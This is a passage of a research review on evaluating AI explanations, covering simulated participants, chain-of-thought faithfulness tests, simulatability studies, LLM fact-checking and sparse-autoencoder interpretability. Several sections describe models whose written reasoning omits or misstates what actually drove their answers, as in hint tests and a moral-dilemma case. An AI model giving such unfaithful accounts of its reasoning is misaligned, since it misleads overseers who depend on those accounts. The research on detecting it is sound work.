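Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, reviewed the use of language models to simulate human participants across the behavioural sciences. In the largest comparison they cite, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, which often make no detectable difference.

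Hullman and colleagues do not think that agreement between language models and people in earlier studies justifies replacing people in a new one. The models can err consistently in one direction, and ruling this out for a new task requires some human data. The group prefers to use the models in exploratory work, where a researcher can run a planned study on them to find confusing instructions or choose among many designs, then test the best designs on people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) extends this approach by using the models' stated reasoning to check whether they interpreted a question as the researcher intended. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations built from abstract concepts, and likewise treats the results as a guide to which human studies are worth funding.

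The other use is statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. Suppose that language models judge 10,000 cases and appear to gain 6 points from an explanation. People judge 500 of the same cases, and the models overstate people's gain on those by 5 points. The corrected estimate is 6 − 5 = 1 point. The human answers measure the models' error, so the models don't need to be right. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats the use of simulated participants in economics as a measurement problem, also concludes that simulated participants can amplify human data but cannot fully replace it.

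The more closely the simulated answers follow the human ones, the fewer human decisions a calibrated estimate needs. For the invented insurance claims, detecting a 1-point effect took about 27,000 human decisions per condition. If language models could account for half of the variation in people's answers, an ideal adjustment would reduce this to about 13,500, but the experiment would still be larger than almost any in this field.

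### Unknown utilities

Decision theory needs a utility function, and for many decisions nobody has written one down. Doctors may, for example, consider a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient than in an old one. The choice of utility function greatly affects the estimated value of information. In the biopsy example, a doctor should order the procedure when the probability of disease is above ε. If half of the patients are ill, perfect information is worth 0.25 when ε is 0.5, but only 0.05 when ε is 0.1 or 0.9, because at those thresholds a doctor already does nearly as well by ordering a biopsy for everyone or for no one.

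Guo and colleagues reply that researchers can evaluate an explanation over a whole family of utility functions, one for each probability threshold at which a person might switch from one action to another. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is the more informative, whatever the true utilities are. They also propose reporting the smallest gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1, but as printed, that minimum is always zero because no information can raise the score at a threshold of 0 or 1. Researchers would first have to choose a plausible range of thresholds, much as Amarasinghe and colleagues did for the cost of a missed fraud.

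Researchers also need cases in which they know the truth. A hospital, for example, does not know whether the patients it never examined were ill. Guo and colleagues used blood tests as a substitute for the truth in their medical example, so the scores are only as reliable as the tests.

### Aims that are not single decisions

People also use explanations to challenge decisions, to learn and to supervise whole systems. Guo and colleagues say their framework covers any use in which someone can define the truth and is uncertain about it when acting. Some of these aims fit fairly well. For example, a refused loan applicant can either appeal or accept the decision, and the state is whether the refusal was a mistake. Her utility would include the cost of the appeal and the value of the loan. This setup leaves out the view that she is owed reasons even if an appeal would fail, because that view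 concerns fair treatment and does not depend on the score.

Learning can also be measured, though it takes longer. Kenny and colleagues define separate measures for different purposes, and for teaching they score what people can do afterwards without the AI. In the human teaching study they adapted, people learned to judge whether someone was over the alcohol limit. Those who had studied counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for those without explanations. An experiment that scored only decisions made with the explanation on the screen would miss this gain. For advice to refused applicants, Kenny and colleagues multiply the chance that a person follows the advice by the benefit of following it, because advice that nobody follows has no value.

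Supervising a whole system fits the framework least well. Guo and colleagues tested a simple case, deciding whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. The explanation was a list of active features, which are patterns that another program had found in the model's internal calculations. An ideal reasoner benefited from each added feature up to the third and gained almost nothing after that. The simulated decision-maker, another language model called Qwen3-14B, kept improving, with accuracy rising by 2 points with three features and 4 with five. This pattern would suggest training users to get more out of the first three features, but as with the other simulations, it is uncertain how well the result applies to people.

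The task also had only two possible models, and the researchers knew which was which. A real overseer usually has one system and no list of what might be wrong with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations because nobody can write down everything a system should achieve. Decision theory, however, requires someone to write down the possible states and a score for each. The researchers who caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma had not listed the possible states in advance.

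## Explanations of language models

Most explanations in the earlier experiments came from a separate method, such as SHAP, applied to a model that produced only a label or a number. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, can write its own explanation. The explanation can come before the answer, as a series of steps called chain-of-thought reasoning, or after it, as a post-hoc explanation. From 2023 on, researchers tested these explanations with computed scores, prediction tasks and decision tasks, much as they had tested heat maps.

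*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision). Fluent text makes the first two easy to confuse, because a language model can produce a sensible-sounding reason for almost any answer, whereas a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a photograph may look odd.

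### Faithfulness tests for written reasoning

A paragraph of reasons doesn't rank the inputs, so researchers cannot delete the top-ranked ones as they do with a heat map. Instead they change something else and check whether the answer or the reasoning responds as it should. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four families of test:

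- Corruption tests alter the written reasoning and run the model again. Researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, or replace it with meaningless symbols such as dots. If the answer depended on the reasoning, the probability of the original answer should fall. If researchers only reword the reasoning, the answer should stay the same.
- Hint tests add a clue to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. If the clue changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful.
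- Attribution tests use Shapley values to measure how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and how much it contributes to the reasoning. They then check whether the two patterns match.
- Unlearning tests change the model. Researchers train it to lose the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then check whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 0.90 after writing out its reasoning, and a test scores the reasoning by how far this probability falls when the reasoning is changed. Inserting a mistake lowers the probability to 0.30, for a score of 0.60. Replacing the reasoning with dots lowers it only to 0.85, for a score of 0.05. The reasoning looks essential in the first test and unnecessary in the second, but both scores can be correct, because a model may reach B without any written steps and still follow misleading steps when they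 are there.

Corruption tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but they do not show whether that reasoning is complete. For example, a lending model might refuse an applicant partly because of her neighbourhood but mention only her income in its reasoning. Changing the sentences about income might well change the decision, so the test would score the reasoning as faithful despite the omission. Unlearning tests have a similar limit, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because they examine only knowledge that the reasoning states.

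Hint tests look for omissions, but they work only if the hint sways the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe a "vanishing signal problem" in which fewer hints change models' answers as the models improve, leaving the test with less to measure. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

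Researchers cannot compare a language model's written explanations with its true reasons, so they describe their tests of these explanations as proxies without a gold standard. They can still check whether the tests agree with each other.

Sun and colleagues trained three fairly small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. For each question, a model wrote several chains of reasoning. The researchers scored these on one test and trained the model to write more like the highest-scoring chain. They then measured whether its scores on the other tests also rose, as they should if all the tests measure the same property.

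Among the four corruption tests, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons for the science questions and 51 of 72 for the logic questions. If the tests were unrelated and half of all scores rose by chance, about 36 of each 72 would have risen. Some conflict between the tests is unavoidable, because a model that ignores its written reasoning will do perfectly on the rewording test and fail the other three. For example, gains did not carry over reliably between the rewording test and the inserted-mistake test.

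Training on the unlearning test gave more consistent results. It raised scores on the tests that alter or compare text in 24 of 30 comparisons for the science questions and 23 of 25 for the logic questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the better target for training. It is still not a gold standard, since several tests could miss the same problems. The researchers left out hint tests because the results depend on how a researcher decides whether the reasoning has acknowledged a hint. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the training made models more likely to state influences they would otherwise leave out.

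The choice of faithfulness test can change which explanations researchers use. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models answered questions correctly after seeing solved examples with explanations. Two faithfulness measures disagreed enough to change which examples were selected. Selecting the examples whose explanations scored as most faithful improved accuracy slightly on average, but lowered it in some cases. Deletion and insertion tests can likewise lead researchers to choose different heat maps.

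### Whether people can judge faithfulness

On a strict view, people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because they see only the text and not the computation that produced the answer. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this view in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They say that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from how plausible it sounds, and that someone has to check it against the model's behaviour.

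Their own system does this checking automatically. A language model drafts an explanation of another program's choice and splits the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, the system runs the program on an edited input. In one example, a program playing a computer game makes a stone pickaxe, and one claim in the draft is that it did so because it was prioritizing gathering iron. The system can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the system drops or rewrites the claim.

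Kim and colleagues scored each explanation by having a language model use it to make five predictions about what the program would do in edited scenes, then running the program on those scenes. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions were correct when the system had checked its claims, compared with 14% for a language model that explained the program without this checking. However, another language model rated the unchecked explanations 0.99 for fluency and the checked ones 0.97. When the system was prompted to reflect on its own draft without running the program, only 18% of the predictions were correct.

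These figures support the claim that how well an explanation is written does not indicate how faithful it is, but they are less useful for measuring faithfulness itself. Kim and colleagues point out that the tests are based on each explanation, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a general strategy. The experiment also had no human participants, so it cannot show how well readers would have distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

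The strict view is most convincing when a reader has only a single explanation. But an explanation usually implies something about how the model behaves on other inputs, and a person can check this by running the model on them. Mayne and colleagues build on this idea, defining a faithful explanation as one that helps its reader better predict the model's answers to similar cases.

In one of their cases, anyone could make such a check by comparing two answers, without knowing how the model works. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, again killing the men. This pattern fits a preference for sparing women better than it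 fits the stated principle.

Comparing a model's behaviour with its explanation can show that the explanation is wrong, but it is harder to show that it is right. Suppose a lending model relies on postcode but its explanation cites income, and the two point the same way for nearly every applicant. The explanation would lead to accurate predictions of the model's decisions despite giving the wrong reason for them. Behaviour that contradicts an explanation is not conclusive either, because a language model may give different answers to the same question on different runs.

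### Predicting answers to related questions

Asking people to predict the answer that an explanation accompanies is a poor test of written explanations because the text usually gives the answer away. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided this by asking readers to predict the model's answers to other questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

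Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability and measure it in four steps:

1. A language model writes several follow-up questions that the explanation might bear on, ten per explanation in one of their two tasks.
2. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decide what answer to each follow-up they imply. If they imply none, the researchers discard the follow-up.
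3. The model answers the remaining follow-ups.
4. The researchers calculate two scores.

precision = (follow-ups on which the model's answer matches the reader's inference) ÷ (all remaining follow-ups)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between the remaining follow-ups)

If six of ten follow-ups remain and the model's answers match on five, precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. "All birds can fly" has higher generality than "eagles have strong wings" because it applies to a wider range of questions. An explanation needs both precision and generality. "Eagles can fly" might be perfectly precise but would give a reader almost no information about other answers.

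The experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The first used yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that pork is uncommon there for religious reasons, but it answered "no" when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there. In the second task, the models had to predict which of two replies to a message people had preferred.

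| Precision | GPT-3.5, reasons before the answer | GPT-3.5, reasons after | GPT-4, reasons before | GPT-4, reasons after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choice between replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Writing the reasons first made no clear difference, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to help. The rows are hard to compare because people drew the inferences for the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4 drew them for the choice between replies. On the choice between replies, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but both levels of agreement were low, at about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

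The precision of about 80% also lacks a baseline, because no group predicted the follow-up answers without seeing an explanation. Guessing would give 50% on a yes-or-no question, and a reader who knows the facts and expects a capable model to get them right would do better. The two models answered about 76% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. The study therefore cannot show how much of the 80% was due to the explanations. The measure does detect very bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

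Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of explanations, meaning their factual correctness and coherence, and compared these ratings with precision across four explanations of the same question. The average correlation was about 0.01 to 0.02, although different raters' scores correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. The researchers warn that training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the model easier to predict.

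A correlation this close to zero is a warning, but the true correlation may be stronger than the measured one because the precision scores are noisy. Each score is based on about six answers, since just over half of the ten follow-ups per explanation were usable.

### Language models as the predictors

By 2026, researchers had largely switched to using other language models for the prediction task. Mayne and colleagues used five to predict the answers of 18 others, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew mostly on public data about individual people, rewritten as short descriptions. In one task, the model being predicted had to say whether a patient had heart disease, and the follow-up question was about a real patient from the same data who differed in at most two features, such as age. Using real patients avoids the strange questions that a language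 model may produce when it invents the follow-ups.

Each predictor saw the original case, the model's answer and the new case, and predicted the new answer once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest possible gain, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

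If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33% of the possible improvement. Dividing by the possible improvement lets researchers compare models that differ in how predictable they are to begin with.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations made predictions of the models' answers more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. This share was largest for diabetes prediction (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%). Between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. The full gain is unattainable because the models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always named the most likely answer would have achieved 78% of the possible gain, compared with the actual 36%.

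Mayne and colleagues then tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model that wrote them. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations led to larger gains in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision process.

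The same figures support a more sceptical reading. Borrowed explanations produced gains of 28% to 33%, depending on the model family, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original computation. The benefit may come largely from general reasons why someone would give that answer, which models with similar training are likely to share. Like the placebo explanations in the fraud study, the borrowed explanations show how much of the effect does not depend on the original content. Reporting only the total gain would overstate how much a model's explanation reveals about that model.

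These predictors measure how much useful information a text contains for a program, not for a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) shows how far the two can differ. The study used yes-or-no questions like those of Chen and colleagues, with seven types of follow-up. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and others changed the original question in a controlled way, for instance by replacing "all" with "some". Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Two language models did the same for the explanations of three models.

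| Who predicted | Gain in accuracy from the explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | About 30 to 32 points |
| Stronger language model | About 15 to 16 points |
| People | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |

The 2-point gain for people is too small to distinguish from zero. With 100 predictions for each of the seven types of follow-up, it amounts to about 14 predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Hong and Roth state in their abstract that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models. This is a generous summary of the human result, since people did slightly worse with explanations on one type of follow-up.

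Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation helped when it contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up. But if the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, participants had to guess, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction.

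The language models probably gained more for two reasons, since they may extract more from the text and may also have guessed more often. Hong and Roth let the models judge whether they had enough information to infer an answer. On one type of question, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from chance, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error. An explanation that encouraged the model to guess would then raise its score even if its guesses were no better. Hase and Bansal had required their participants to answer every question for a similar reason.

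On the questions that people answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is much weaker support for replacing people with a language model than Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4, but the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 what an explanation logically implied, whereas Hong and Roth asked people and a language model to guess what a model would do, which leaves more room for personal strategies.

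### Checking facts with generated explanations

Most people who use a language model care more about whether its answer is true than about predicting its next one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers judge factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation of whether the claim was true, and others read passages found by a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate, but those who read explanations were faster.

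The averages combine cases where the language model's explanation was right with cases where it was wrong, and people tended to accept it even when it was wrong. Si and colleagues tried to correct this by showing an argument for the claim next to an argument against it. Reading both arguments reduced overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than reading the search results. Showing the explanation with the search results was also no better than showing the search results alone.

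This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps when people can use it to verify the answer. A retrieved passage comes from outside the model, so a reader can compare it with the claim. The model generates both its explanation and its verdict, so both may contain the same mistake. Because the explanation included the verdict as well as the reasons, the experiment cannot separate their effects. With 80 people spread over several conditions, it could also have missed modest differences in accuracy.

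Experiments with news and political statements found similar errors. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered randomised experiment, participants saw political headlines, some of them with a language model's fact check. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its fact checks, unlike those written by people, did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

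People believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its answer was uncertain. *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) likewise reports that the fact checks sometimes lowered trust in true news. A developer who measured only how many false headlines the model identified would have expected a clear benefit.

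Crowdworkers in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* judged whether statements were truthful, with and without a language model's labels and explanations. Those who saw the model's information tended to overestimate how truthful statements were, and wrong labels misled them. However, they reported less confidence in the mistakes they made by relying on the model, whereas in Hong and Roth's study explanations raised confidence far more than accuracy. If the pattern is reliable, an organisation could recheck the judgements people were less confident in, though self-reported confidence may not separate good from bad judgements well enough for this.

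These experiments suggest giving people independent evidence as well as reasons. *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study that Sun includes in the thesis, treats evidence and written explanations as separate aids for people checking a model's verdict. Testing the two separately is useful because a well-written summary can misstate its sources, and readers can discover this only by opening the sources.

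### Describing a model's internal features

Some researchers try to explain a language model without relying on the model's own explanations. For each word it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that re-expresses such a list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as a country or a type of grammatical error. Each feature then needs a description of what it responds to, but there are far too many for people to describe by hand.

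Researchers at OpenAI published an automated method in 2023, for neurons, which are the individual units whose outputs make up some of these lists. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads passages marked with how strongly the neuron responds to each word, and writes a short description, such as "words related to Canada".
2. A language model that sees only the description predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of other passages.
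3. The score compares the predicted responses with the real ones, and is close to 1 when they rise and fall together.

This is forward prediction with one neuron in place of the whole model and a program in place of the human participant. OpenAI applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Other researchers later used the same approach to score descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features.

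A good score means that the description predicts when a feature is active, but it leaves open whether the feature influences the output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, give reasons to treat these as separate questions. They ran five models on each question twice, once with a direct answer and once with written reasoning, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active when the model answered. They then removed the features that both runs shared and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

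Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of random other features had almost no effect. Yet the overlap between the two runs hardly predicted the size of the fall. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average fall 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. Wang and colleagues did not score descriptions, but their overlap measure has the same limitation, because it records when features are active, not what they do. They also found that features with a strong effect on the answer did not always correspond to anything in the written reasoning. However, removing the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter partly because they are strongly active.

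In 2025, some researchers began to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. To improve sparse autoencoders, they had relied largely on computed scores, such as how accurately the features reproduced the model's internal activations, and it was unclear whether better scores made the features more useful. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an influential test in which the task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request absent from the training examples.

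The team compared detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features with a simple alternative, a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and does not need any features. The linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar requests, and the feature-based detectors did worse. They might have been expected to do especially well on these requests if the features captured the concepts that the model uses. Training a sparse autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

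In response, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless. One task cannot show how useful a method is. Probes need labelled examples, so they can detect only what their users already know to look for. A sparse autoencoder's features might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to label. A fair test of that advantage would need a model with a hidden fault.

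Guo and colleagues have a reservation about this "pragmatic" turn. They argue that improvement on a concrete task is a straightforward criterion, but hard to interpret without some theory of which task to choose and how well anyone could do on it. On the harmful-request task, the near-perfect probe shows how well anyone could do, so the model's internal numbers must have contained the information, and the features had lost some of it or made it harder to use.

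Interpretability researchers who favour this approach call such a test a "proxy task" because it stands in for a larger aim, such as making AI systems safe. In research on decision support, the term means nearly the opposite, a task that replaces the practical one, such as predicting a model's output instead of deciding a case. For the interpretability researchers, the proxy task is the practical task, and earlier computed scores had failed to predict performance on it.

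The two traditions also differ in who uses the explanation. In Google DeepMind's test, a program combined the features, and no person read descriptions of them. The result is good evidence about which detector to install, but it doesn't show whether a list of described features would help an auditor find more faults in a model.
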